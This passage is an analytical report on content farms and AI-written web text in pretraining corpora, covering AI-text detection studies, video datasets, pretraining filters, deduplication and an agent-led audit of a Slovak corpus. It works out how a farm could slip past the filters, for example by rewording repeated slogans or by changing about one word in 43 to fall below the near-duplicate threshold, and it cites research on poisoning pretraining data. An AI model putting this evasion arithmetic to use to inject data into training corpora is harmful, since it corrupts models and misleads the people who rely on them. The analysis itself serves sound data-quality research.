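Visokay and colleagues estimated f from crawls made before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those crawls. They estimated s from collections of text of known origin, in which the detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English. If the detector flagged 25% of pages, these rates would give a true share of (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. Their full statistical model estimates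 the shares and the error rates together, and lets them vary with features such as a page's language, length, and domain type and tier.

They concluded that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% in the most central tier of domains, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% in the least central tier. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain only changed these two figures to 11.1% and 26.7%, so those factors explain very little of the gap.

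The two least central tiers hold 99% of domains and 70.5% of pages, and they account for almost four-fifths of the increase since the end of 2021. Common Crawl favors well-linked sites, so it collects fewer pages per domain from these tiers than from the others, but most of the crawl still comes from these tiers, where AI text is most common.

The estimate is more reliable for English than for other languages. The main detector, Pangram, caught only 36% of the AI-generated text in a multilingual test collection, so each detection stands for nearly three AI pages. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were also in languages for which the researchers had no test data. The estimates were 17.0% for pages with no English and 32.8% for English-only pages. A second detector, Binoculars, checked the English text but did hardly better than chance on ordinary web pages, so the result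 depends heavily on Pangram. But two of the study's simplifications lower the estimate. It treated any AI text from before 2022 as human, and it assumed that the two detectors' misses were unrelated when they overlapped.

### Whole sites written by language models

He and Govindan classified whole sites, which is closer to how farms operate. They looked for sites whose informational prose came mostly or entirely from a language model. For each site, they took English pages with at least 200 tokens, then removed those that failed the quality filter of Dolma, an open training corpus, or mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the site. They classified a site only if at least 15 pages remained.

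The researchers then scored each page with Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is to language models. AI-generated text tends to score lower. A single page's score is unreliable, so they described each site by nine numbers, the scores below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its pages fell. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers, using sites archived in 2014 as human examples. For AI examples, they had language models write new text for every page of some of those same sites.

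The classifier missed about 15% of the AI sites when given one page per site, but only 1.5% when given 15 pages. It wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites. A low false-alarm rate is essential when most sites are human. If 5% of sites were AI-dominated, about one in six flagged sites would be human at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about one in 45 at 0.12%. One false alarm was htmlbible.com, because the Bible appears so often in the training data of the detector's models that its verses look as predictable as AI text.

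Of 117,069 sites sampled from Common Crawl between 2020 and July 2026, the method classified 7.3% as AI-dominated. The share was much higher among newer sites. It was 2.0% for sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025, and 20.9% for early 2026. The last figure covers only the 2,839 sites that were new to the sample in 2026, not all sites in the archive.

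The decline after early 2025 is probably not real. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 sites with Wix's newly updated AI website builder, and their method missed all of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector from Pangram recognised all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. If site owners keep moving to newer models, the free tools will miss a growing share of what they publish.

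He and Govindan needed clean prose for their detector, so they counted only pages that had passed Dolma's filter, which drops text that is repetitive, broken or full of lists. The AI-dominated sites they found are therefore publishing text that at least one real training filter accepts. The count leaves out AI-written sites that publish mostly keyword lists or very short pages.

He and Govindan also looked for common owners. Sites that share a Google AdSense account send their advertising revenue to the same account holder, and 17.3% of AI-dominated sites shared an account, compared with 8.8% of other sites. The 18 recipe and lifestyle sites were one such group. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another group of 32 sites had no advertisements or affiliate links. They ran on identical code and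 linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings.

The AI-dominated sites relied more on one-off visits than on regular readers, so they had less to lose by disappointing a reader. Only 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and 2.3% used tools such as newsletter services to build an audience, compared with 7.1%. The differences remained when the researchers compared sites of the same kind.

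Search engines still send readers to these sites. In 2025 He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, with queries taken from wikiHow titles. The top 20 results included at least one AI-dominated site for 63.5% of the queries, and such sites ranked almost as high as the others. Demand Media's eHow once competed for the same kind of search.

### Why neither figure is the share of farmed content

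Both studies classify text by how it was made, but whether it is farmed depends on why it was made and in what volume. Visokay and colleagues' two least central tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. If the breeder uses a chatbot to tidy up a page, that page counts towards the 24%, even though it isn't farmed. He and Govindan partly avoid this problem by excluding sites where a person wrote the text and a model only polished it. However, their AI-dominated sites still include those of plumbers, heating contractors and clinics that use AI text to describe a real service.

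The studies also miss farmed text that people wrote. The total share of farmed pages, F, depends on two unknown numbers, the farmed share of AI pages (a) and the farmed share of human pages (h). With AI text on 24% of pages,

F = 0.24a + 0.76h.

If half the AI pages (a) and 5% of the human pages (h) were farmed, F would be about 16%. If a were only 10%, with the same h, F would be about 6%. These values of a and h are guesses, and the data don't favor either pair. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of AI-dominated sites in their Common Crawl sample and on 59.9% of the rest, but their category includes any business with something to sell.

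Pages are also an awkward unit for measuring training data. A model learns from tokens, so a 3,000-word article counts for far more than a 100-word one. Developers then change the proportions again when they filter and mix the text.

An audit of an older corpus illustrates how hard it is to find farms after the fact. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an English corpus of about 156 billion tokens that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. Baack lists C4 among the filtered versions developers have used most. Google's patent database supplied more of its text than any other site, followed by Wikipedia. Some of the patents came from countries that require other languages and had been machine-translated into English. C4 therefore contained a good deal of machine-made text more than three years before ChatGPT, though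 translated patents are not farmed content.

No content farm stood out among the largest domains, which also included several major newspapers. This is weak evidence that farms were rare, because ranking domains by size favours large single sites over networks of small ones. In 2023 the Washington Post reporters Schaul, Chen and Tiku categorised C4's websites for *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart*, but could not place about a third of them, mostly because the sites no longer existed. These may well include abandoned farms, along with old blogs and the websites of closed restaurants.

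### How video gets into training data

Farmed videos can reach a model as text or as images and sound. Common Crawl offers mainly the text. YouTube is among the highest-ranked domains in its link graph, according to Burns, so the per-domain limits allow many YouTube pages. But the crawler does not fetch the videos, and it misses the comments because it does not run scripts. A saved page contains the title, the description and a lot of code. Many titles and descriptions are too short to pass the kind of length rule that both AI-text studies used. Even the long, keyword-filled "Wrong Heads" title is well below 200 tokens.

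Articles about the videos are more likely to enter training data. News reports on Elsagate contain hundreds of words of ordinary prose, and many appeared on well-linked sites, some of which have since blocked AI crawlers. A text-only model may therefore have been trained on more criticism of these videos than text from them. This is an inference from the selection rules, and confirming it would require searching an actual corpus for both kinds of page. The video titles that are included are also poor indicators of what the videos show, as Papadamou and colleagues found.

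Spoken farmed content enters training data through transcripts. The Pile, an open corpus released by the research group EleutherAI in 2020, included a set of YouTube subtitles. In 2024 Gilbertson and Reisner, reporting for Proof News, found that the subtitles came from 173,536 videos on more than 48,000 channels, and that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had used them to train AI. People had written these captions, which probably kept out many cheaply made videos because their makers had little reason to write any.

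Automatic transcription removes that obstacle. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had used its speech-recognition program Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and had trained GPT-4 on the text. Such programs can transcribe any video with speech, including farmed ones. For many of the children's videos, though, the transcript would be little more than the words of a nursery rhyme, and would omit images such as one character's head on another's body.

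Models trained on images can take in more farmed content. Common Crawl's derived files record the links and short descriptions of images on each page, and LAION used these records to find and download images for LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned images. Video thumbnails, which revealed more than titles did in Papadamou and colleagues' tests, could enter training data the same way when other sites display them.

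Developers of video models train on the clips themselves, and how they choose clips can affect how much farmed video they collect. HowTo100M, a research dataset from 2019, contains 136 million clips from 1.2 million narrated instructional videos. The videos were found by searching YouTube for tasks listed on wikiHow, so YouTube's search ranking affected which ones were included. Videos made to fit popular how-to searches would have a good chance of entering a dataset built this way. According to internal documents that 404 Media published in 2024, staff at the video company Runway instead listed particular channels to collect from, including those of Disney, Pixar and Netflix. Choosing channels by hand favours professional work, although it also gives a model the original characters that farmed videos imitate.

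Google has the easiest access to YouTube videos because it owns the site. It confirmed to CNBC in 2025 that it trains AI models on some of them, but did not say which. If Google excluded channels that YouTube refuses to pay, the videos it trains on would include far less farmed content than a random selection, but outsiders can't check whether it does this.

Reisner later reported in the Atlantic that at least 13 datasets used or shared by AI developers contained more than 15 million YouTube videos. Like the totals from Proof News and the New York Times, this one includes no separate count of children's or farmed videos. Where a dataset lists its videos' YouTube addresses, researchers could produce such a count by matching the channels against known farms, or by having people label a random sample, as Papadamou and colleagues did for search results and recommendations. Deleted videos would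 be a problem, since a dataset may still contain clips that are no longer on YouTube.

### What developers do not disclose

Outsiders don't have a list of the data sources used to train the leading commercial models. Baack reviewed 47 text models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number could be higher, because some developers revealed too little to tell. OpenAI gave no information about GPT-4's training data, and Meta gave none about Llama 2's.

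To estimate how much farmed text a language model was trained on, researchers would need to know which pages its developer collected, which of them the filters removed, and how often the rest appeared in training. A published crawl like Common Crawl helps establish only which pages were collected, and only for developers who use it. Large companies also run their own crawlers, which may select pages differently from Common Crawl, and buy data from publishers.

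The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template, large developers list the top 10% of the domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. This list could reveal a big farm on a single domain but miss a network that supplies as much text by spreading the same articles over hundreds of small domains.

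## How pretraining filters decide what to keep

Most pages that a crawler saves never reach a language model. For Olmo 3's web data, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. The final training mix used text from 3.15 billion of them, about one in 80. Many of the rest were duplicates.

Suppose a content farm publishes a 1,000-word guide to massaging a stressed dog, in fluent English, and puts slightly altered copies on 40 domains. The outcome at each step below is an inference from the published rules.

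### Rules based on countable features

The Olmo 3 team first used Resiliparse to extract the text from each page's code. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, and that models trained on more carefully extracted text scored better. Menus left in the text may also cause a later rule to drop the dog guide.

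Heuristic filters then removed most of the pool.

| Step | What it removes | Documents (billions) | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Addresses containing banned words | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 103.4 | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves heavily | 32.1 | 12.5% |
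| Line cleaning | Documents with almost nothing left after the removal of lines such as "items in cart" | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents that a classifier does not recognise as English | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| Sentences | Documents with many suspect sentences, such as strings of capitalised words | 9.3 | 3.7% |

The first four steps removed 76% of the pool, and the English filter removed another 2.4%. The line and sentence rules brought the total removed to about 85%, leaving 38.7 billion documents.

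The dog guide would probably pass all seven steps. The biggest cuts remove pages with little running text, while the guide is of medium length and written in ordinary sentences. Pages of stitched-together search tags, like the adult keyword farms in the Slovak corpus, are more likely to fail. For academic PDFs, the team also dropped any document in which spam or search-optimisation keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. For web pages, the only spam rule they describe is a filter for common spam phrases.

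The repetition rules come closest to a typical habit of farmed writing. One of them measures how much of a page consists of duplicated lines:

r = characters in duplicated lines / all characters

Here is a short sample with one repeated slogan.

| Line | Characters |
|---|---|
| Gently rub the dog's ears and neck. | 35 |
| Calm your stressed dog today! | 29 |
| Move slowly down along the spine. | 33 |
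| Calm your stressed dog today! | 29 |
| Stop if the dog pulls away from you. | 36 |

If only the second copy of the slogan counts as a duplicate, r is 29/162, or 0.18. FineWeb drops pages with an r of 0.1 or above, so this text would be removed. MassiveText, the corpus used for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, had a limit of 0.2 and would have kept it. The full guide has about 6,000 characters, so even five uses of the slogan give an r of only 4 × 29/6,000, or about 0.02, which is under both limits. The farm could also write "Calm your anxious dog today!" the second time, which this rule would not count as a duplicate.

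### Removing copies

The 40 copies put the farm at greater risk because filtering can remove duplicates. The Olmo 3 team first removed exact duplicates, which cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Many of the duplicates were the same page saved in several crawls. Changing a single character gets a copy past this step, so the team then looked for near-copies.

A standard way to compare two documents is to break each one into overlapping sequences of five words. The guide's title would give "how to massage a dog", "to massage a dog that" and so on. The Jaccard similarity of documents A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

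J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A 1,000-word article has 996 such sequences, assuming none occurs twice. If a copy replaces one word in the middle, five sequences change. The two versions share 991 sequences and have 1,001 between them, so J is 0.99. With k replacements spread through the article,

J = (996 − 5k) / (996 + 5k).

The Olmo 3 team set its search for near-copies to target a similarity of about 0.80. On a page of about 1,000 words, replacing 22 words gives a similarity of 0.801 and replacing 23 gives 0.793, so a farm can get below the target by changing about one word in 43. The team counted tokens instead of words, which would shift these numbers slightly.

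Comparing every pair among nearly 13 billion documents would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, because any sequence in the combined set is equally likely to produce it, and the documents match only if they share that sequence. The Olmo 3 team used 26 groups of 11 hash functions and flagged a pair if all 11 numbers matched in at least one group. The chance of this is

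P = 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶.

The chance that two documents are flagged as near-duplicates is almost 100% at a similarity of 0.99, about 90% at 0.8 and about 9% at 0.6. The team then checked the flagged groups more closely to remove false alarms.

To save time, they divided the documents into 32 parts and searched for near-copies only within each part. If the farm's 40 copies landed in these parts at random, about 23 parts would contain at least one, since 32 × (1 − (31/32)⁴⁰) ≈ 23. The search would leave one copy in each of those parts, so about 23 nearly identical guides would survive. A final step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, again within separate parts of the corpus, and left 9.7 billion documents. It would probably cut some text from these guides.

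In each group of near-copies, the team kept the version with the latest crawl date. This could favour a farm that copies other people's articles, because the farm's copy stays if the crawler saved it after the original.

Removing more duplicates can raise the share of junk. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls, the oldest crawls lost about 90% of their text. In a crawl from 2013, the remaining 10% was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and appear in many crawls, while throwaway pages appear in only one. The team then deduplicated each crawl separately.

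They then used the better and worse versions of the 2013 crawl to design new heuristic filters. They measured more than 50 features of both versions, chose 16 candidate cut-offs where the two differed, and kept the three that most improved the scores of small test models. One was the limit of 0.1 on duplicated lines. The other two drop pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, or where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. The dog guide would pass both of these because it is written in full paragraphs.

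Deduplication also doesn't remove 40 differently worded guides to massaging dogs. A language model could write them for about 50 cents, at the illustrative price of 1.3 cents per article.

### Classifiers that score quality

Fixed rules can't separate a useful guide from fluent padding, so many developers add a quality classifier. Two open classifiers have been especially influential, and they are based on quite different definitions of quality.

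Penedo and colleagues built the first to select FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. They asked Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The instructions told it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have been very expensive, so the team trained a small model to imitate the ratings. An existing program converts a page x into a list of numbers, e(x), that represents its content. The classifier then calculates a weighted sum,

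s(x) = w · e(x) + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b to bring s(x) close to Llama's rating. The team rounded the result and kept pages that scored at least 3. On 50,000 pages held back from training, the classifier scored 82% on F1, a measure that falls with both false alarms and misses. This measures agreement with Llama, not with teachers or other human readers.

FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A small model trained on it scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a test of science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

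*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second classifier, usually called the DCLM classifier. It scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference set that combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes this set as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

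The classifier uses fastText, a fast program for sorting text. It assigns a list of numbers, v, to every word and every pair of neighbouring words, averages the lists over the page, and turns the result into a probability:

P(reference | page) = σ(w · v̄ + b)

v̄ is the average, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because of the averaging, sentence order hardly matters. Shuffling the steps of the dog guide would change only the word pairs where sentences meet, so the score would stay almost the same.

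*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, reports that DCLM's final corpus keeps the highest-scoring 10% of documents. *FLUX*, by Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), gives the cut-off as a probability of 0.018. The classifier therefore scores most web pages as very unlike the reference set, and a page can pass with only a slight resemblance to it.

Ettinger and colleagues trained a similar classifier for Olmo 3. They added two more collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to the reference texts, and used ordinary web pages as the negative examples.

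This training could favour AI-written farm articles. Chatbots wrote much of the reference set, while the negative examples are web pages, so the classifier can use phrases typical of chatbots to tell the two apart. A dog guide written by a chatbot would contain more of these phrases than one by an eHow freelancer. However, the reference texts also explain things and answer questions, and people wrote the Reddit posts among them, so the classifier may mainly reward clear explanation. Newer chatbots may also write differently from GPT-4.

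Comparing scores for human and AI articles on the same subjects would help to separate these explanations. He and Govindan have already made AI versions of human-written sites. Scoring both versions with DCLM's classifier would take little computing and would show whether AI authorship raises the score, although those sites are not necessarily content farms.

### What the classifiers do to different kinds of page

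Wettig and colleagues made a broader measurement with WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The formats include academic writing, personal blogs, comment sections, tutorials, legal notices and "Spam / Ads", which covers keyword stuffing, short advertisements and pages with no apparent purpose. The team used a large Llama model to label sample pages and trained small classifiers to imitate it. They then used the classifiers to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens that had already been filtered with heuristics and deduplicated.

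The researchers selected the 30 billion tokens from this corpus that each quality classifier scored highest. The table shows some formats' share of tokens before and after selection.

| Format | Whole corpus | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
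| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both reduce spam, but FineWeb-Edu's reduces it much more. Each classifier keeps about 15% of all tokens, but FineWeb-Edu's keeps about 3% of spam and ads and DCLM's keeps about 10%. Listicles such as "10 best beds for anxious dogs" keep almost the same share under both.

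None of the 24 formats corresponds to farmed content. A page of stuffed keywords counts as spam, and a list of affiliate recommendations probably counts as a listicle. The dog guide counts as a tutorial, a format that both classifiers favour, but WebOrganizer puts pets under Home & Hobbies, whose share falls from 5.9% to 3.0% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and to 2.4% with DCLM's. If the effects of format and topic multiply, the share of guides like this one stays about the same under FineWeb-Edu (1.86 × 0.51 ≈ 0.95) and falls by about 40% under DCLM (1.42 × 0.41 ≈ 0.58).

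These figures are weak evidence about AI-written farms, because the corpus comes from crawls made before 2023, when the web had little text from language models. The labels are also imperfect. On pages where the large model was confident, the small format classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the worst format. Noise could easily explain the small differences for listicles, but not the drop in product pages.

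The classifiers also change how much of the training text is about personal relationships. Pages on family, friends and community make up 4.8% of the corpus, 4.4% of DCLM's selection and 1.3% of FineWeb-Edu's. A strict educational filter may remove farmed relationship advice, but it also removes much of the other writing about how people treat one another.

### From scores to a training mix

A low score does not always remove a page. Ettinger and colleagues used the scores to decide how often each page should appear in training. They divided the pool into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and ranked the pages in each topic by quality. They dropped the bottom 40% and set the number of appearances for the rest with a curve:

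f(x) = C(x − 0.4)ᵖ e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4

Here x is a page's rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and f(x) is the average number of times a page at that rank appears. The team chose C, p and λ separately for each topic to reach the desired number of tokens, without letting the best 5% of pages appear more than seven times on average.

The final mix took 4.51 trillion tokens from a web pool of 8.14 trillion, so each token in the pool appeared 0.55 times on average. In the simplest version of the curve, where p = 1 and λ = 0, C would have to be about 3.1 to produce that average. A page in the lowest surviving band would then have roughly an 8% chance of appearing, while one in the top band would appear about 1.8 times. So two farm articles that both pass the filters can have very different weights in training.

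The dog guide is ranked only against other pages about homes and hobbies, so the number of farmed pages in that topic affects which pages are kept. Suppose the filter removes the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in a topic. If the topic has 100 ordinary pages, 60 are kept. A farm then adds 50 fluent pages that all score higher than the lowest 60 ordinary ones. The filter now removes those 60 ordinary pages and keeps the other 40, along with all 50 farmed pages.

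The team also adjusted each topic's share of the data. They trained many tiny models on different mixes of topics, fitted equations that predicted test results from the proportions, and chose the mix with the best predicted average. This greatly increased the share of science and software and reduced the share of most other topics.

Some developers rewrite the pages that score badly. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite low-rated documents in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors while keeping useful information. This produced 336 billion tokens. A farm article rewritten this way could lose its slogans but keep its claims about what dogs or their owners want.

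### How developers judge a filter

Developers mostly judge filters by benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained two small models on each version of their data, kept everything else the same, and compared the models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Su and colleagues sorted their pages into 20 bands by classifier score, continued training a larger model on each band, and gave each band a final quality label based on the resulting model's average score on nine tests.

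Gowtham and colleagues used benchmark questions to build their filter. They compared about a million web pages with the training questions of nine benchmarks and scored each page by its closest match. They trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10%, and kept any page that passed either this classifier or DCLM's. They measured success on the same nine benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to raise scores on those benchmarks, but it defines quality as resemblance to their questions.

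The choice of benchmark can change which pages seem valuable. Wettig and colleagues estimated the best mix of formats and topics for MMLU and for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Tutorials, 3.6% of the corpus, rose to 5.3% in the MMLU mix and 20.2% in the HellaSwag mix. The larger rise is unsurprising, since many HellaSwag passages come from wikiHow. Pages on family and friends fell from 4.8% to 0.1% in the MMLU mix but rose to 6.1% in the HellaSwag mix. A developer who cares only about MMLU would have reason to remove nearly all pages on family and friends.

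Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested the value of different kinds of writing more directly. They used an automatic classifier to sort a web corpus by kind, then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each kind for up to 100 billion tokens. The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites averaged 39.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for news and 44.7% each for instructions and opinion writing. A model trained on the unsorted mix averaged 45.7%, and the best combination, which included instructions, descriptions and opinion, reached 47.5%.

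These results give developers a reason to drop advertising copy and keep how-to guides and opinion writing. But farms produce guides and opinion writing too. A farmed dog guide would count as instructions and an affiliate review as opinion, and the experiment did not separate farmed examples from others. Myntti and colleagues also trained only one model for each kind of text, so small differences may be due to chance. News scored poorly, but few people would conclude that a model has nothing to learn from journalism, so such scores do not capture everything useful in a text.

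One of the nine benchmarks, Social IQa, asks about social situations, such as how somebody is likely to feel or what they might do next. It gave developers little useful information because accuracy rose by at most about three percentage points during training, whatever kind of text the model was trained on. Even a clear improvement would show only that a model can predict people's reactions, not whether it had learned to treat clickbait or constant selling as something people want.

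Penedo and colleagues checked how their finished corpora describe groups of people. In FineWeb, the most skewed associations linked religion with intimacy, in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles". FineWeb-Edu had fewer of these and more associations that suit history and health lessons, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". The educational filter, which the team chose for its effect on test scores, therefore also changed how the text described people.

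## What the filters miss and what they remove by mistake

Whether filtering makes farmed content rarer depends on how much of everything else it removes. Suppose farmed pages make up a share f of a crawl and survive filtering at rate r, while other pages survive at rate s. The farmed share of the remaining pages is then

f′ = f·r / (f·r + (1 − f)·s).

Suppose 10% of pages are farmed and a filter keeps 10% of the other pages. If it keeps 3% of the farmed pages, their share falls to 3.2%. If it keeps 20% of them, their share rises to 18.2%, even though the filter discards most of them.

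The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of farmed pages to other pages. Filtering multiplies the odds by r/s, so a pipeline can discard 99% of a crawl and leave the farmed share unchanged if r equals s. When several filters run in a row, their ratios multiply. If length rules keep farmed pages twice as often as other pages, because much of the web is very short, and a quality classifier then keeps them half as often, the two effects cancel out. The same calculation works for any group of pages, including those a developer would want to keep.

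### A content farm in the Slovak part of FineWeb2

The Slovak part of FineWeb2 contains one of the best-measured cases of a farm that passed the filters. This part holds 26.5 million documents from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024. Šuppa and colleagues gave their AI agent eleven tools for counting, searching and reading these documents. The agent could read at most 300 documents per run, but this limit did not apply to counting. The researchers asked it to find systematic defects without naming any. For each defect, the agent had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, measure how many the rule matched, and record any evidence against its own conclusion. The researchers ran the agent three times, at $2.21 to $2.84 per run.

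All three runs found the same farm, which had 1,408,437 documents (5.32% of the corpus) on 2,851 subdomains of Google's free Firebase hosting service. The subdomain names combine a financial phrase, such as the Slovak for "how to get rich", with random letters. The pages string together fragments about investing, cryptocurrency, news and unrelated questions, and some switch to another language halfway through. They average 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so the farm accounts for 12.3% of the words.

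The farm also grew and shrank quickly. It was almost absent before 2022, reached 38.7% of the Slovak documents from one crawl in early 2023, and had fallen to 0.39% by the last crawl. It made up 15.9% of documents across the eight newest crawls, so a developer who preferred recent text would have taken in about three times as much farm text as the overall figure suggests.

Language identification and deduplication do not test whether a page makes sense, and neither filtered out these pages. FineWeb2's language filter required a score of at least 0.667 for Slovak, and the farm's pages averaged 0.98. Three other language identifiers unanimously labelled 87% of the pages as Slovak. Almost none of the pages had a near-copy for deduplication to remove, probably because each one combined different fragments.

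Stricter settings would have increased the farm's share of the corpus. Šuppa and colleagues counted the documents that had a language score of at least 0.9, belonged to a group of no more than two near-copies, and were classified as Slovak by all three extra identifiers. Of the farm's documents, 86.6% met these conditions, compared with 52.0% of the rest. By the formula above, keeping only these documents would raise the farm's share of documents from 5.3% to about 8.6%. Its share of words would rise from 12.3% to about 19%, assuming that a page's length did not affect whether it was kept.

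To check the agent's findings, a native speaker labelled samples of documents without seeing their addresses or knowing which rule had selected them. A document counted as defective if it was junk or was not properly Slovak. The annotator marked 14 of the 19 documents selected by the farm rule as defective, compared with 2 of 25 random documents. With so few labels, the true rate among documents matching the farm rule could be from 51% to 88%, or roughly 720,000 to 1.24 million defective documents. The other five could be farm pages that seemed usable to the annotator, or ordinary websites, since the rule matches everything on the hosting service. Only one person labelled the documents, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree.

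The labels supported five of the agent's other six findings, which concerned adult keyword spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak. They did not support the finding about the machine-translated health articles. Those articles are long, so they make up 0.28% of documents but 3.22% of words. The researchers kept the rule and marked it as unconfirmed. The results for the two networks probably differed because the Firebase pages are incoherent and the translated ones are fluent.

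A random sample of 300 Slovak documents would contain about 16 pages from the Firebase farm. For comparison, the researchers gave the same AI model four samples of 300 documents, each chosen by a fixed method, and no tools for exploring further. Three of the four samples led the model to the farm, at a cost of little more than $1 each. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages, and its makers had acknowledged that they could not test each one and asked users to review the filtering in their own languages. In this case, reading a few hundred pages would have been enough to find the farm.

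### Reusable tests

The agent's rules can serve as tests for later versions of the corpus. The test for the Firebase farm fails if the farm's share of documents exceeds 1.2 times the measured 5.32%. All seven rules use information the corpus already stores, such as web addresses and language scores, so a single computer can apply them to 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds. Classifying every document with a language model would cost $12,000 to $90,000, and a developer would have to pay again for each new crawl. Dropping everything the seven rules match would remove 6.1% of the documents and 16.3% of the words.

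The tests recognise only patterns the agent has already found. The Firebase farm could escape the rule that targets it by moving to another host. The adult spam peaked around 2020 and had nearly disappeared from the newest crawls, so the rules for it catch very little there. Some of the Firebase subdomains have Swedish names, so the same operation may have published in Swedish too, but the researchers ran the agent on only one language.

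A search index makes it easier to check for suspected farmed content. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed 1.5 terabytes of a filtered version of FineWeb2 in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. An exact-phrase search of the German text took less than a tenth of a second on average, so someone who noticed a farm's slogan could quickly count its appearances.

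Farmed text can complicate such counts. One of their test searches was for "halt die Fresse", a rude German way of telling somebody to shut up. Several of the best matches appear to be pages that software built around the phrase, mixing it with words such as "translations" and "video" on unrelated domains. A count of the phrase would partly measure what site owners expected people to search for, as well as how often Germans use it.

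### How often nonsense and comments survive

The Slovak audit measured what was left after filtering, while other researchers have put known kinds of text through the filters and measured how much passed. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran machine-made nonsense pages from Common Crawl's archive through their own reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline. The pipeline kept 3.0% of the pages from one website and 69.1% from another, compared with 8.7% of a raw sample of the crawl.

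By these rates, filtering would cut the first site's share of pages to about a third of what it was and multiply the second's by about eight. Comparison with the raw sample makes both survival rates look high, though, because only 28.1% of the sample was in English and FineWeb keeps only English text. If all the surviving pages were English, about 31% of the English pages survived. Pages from the first site were about a tenth as likely to survive as English pages overall, while pages from the second were still more than twice as likely. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the filters respond to a page's format and do not check its content. A low survival rate for one set of nonsense pages is therefore weak evidence of how the filters would treat another set, or farm articles that do make sense, such as the dog guide.

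*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) measured how often reader comments, a more ordinary kind of text, pass filters modelled on those for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Of the comments that survived text extraction, 7.2% passed the remaining filters. These filters accept or reject whole pages, so the figure also depends on the articles above the comments. It doesn't show that the filters can tell a sincere comment from spam, and it isn't comparable with the rates for nonsense, which come from a different pipeline.

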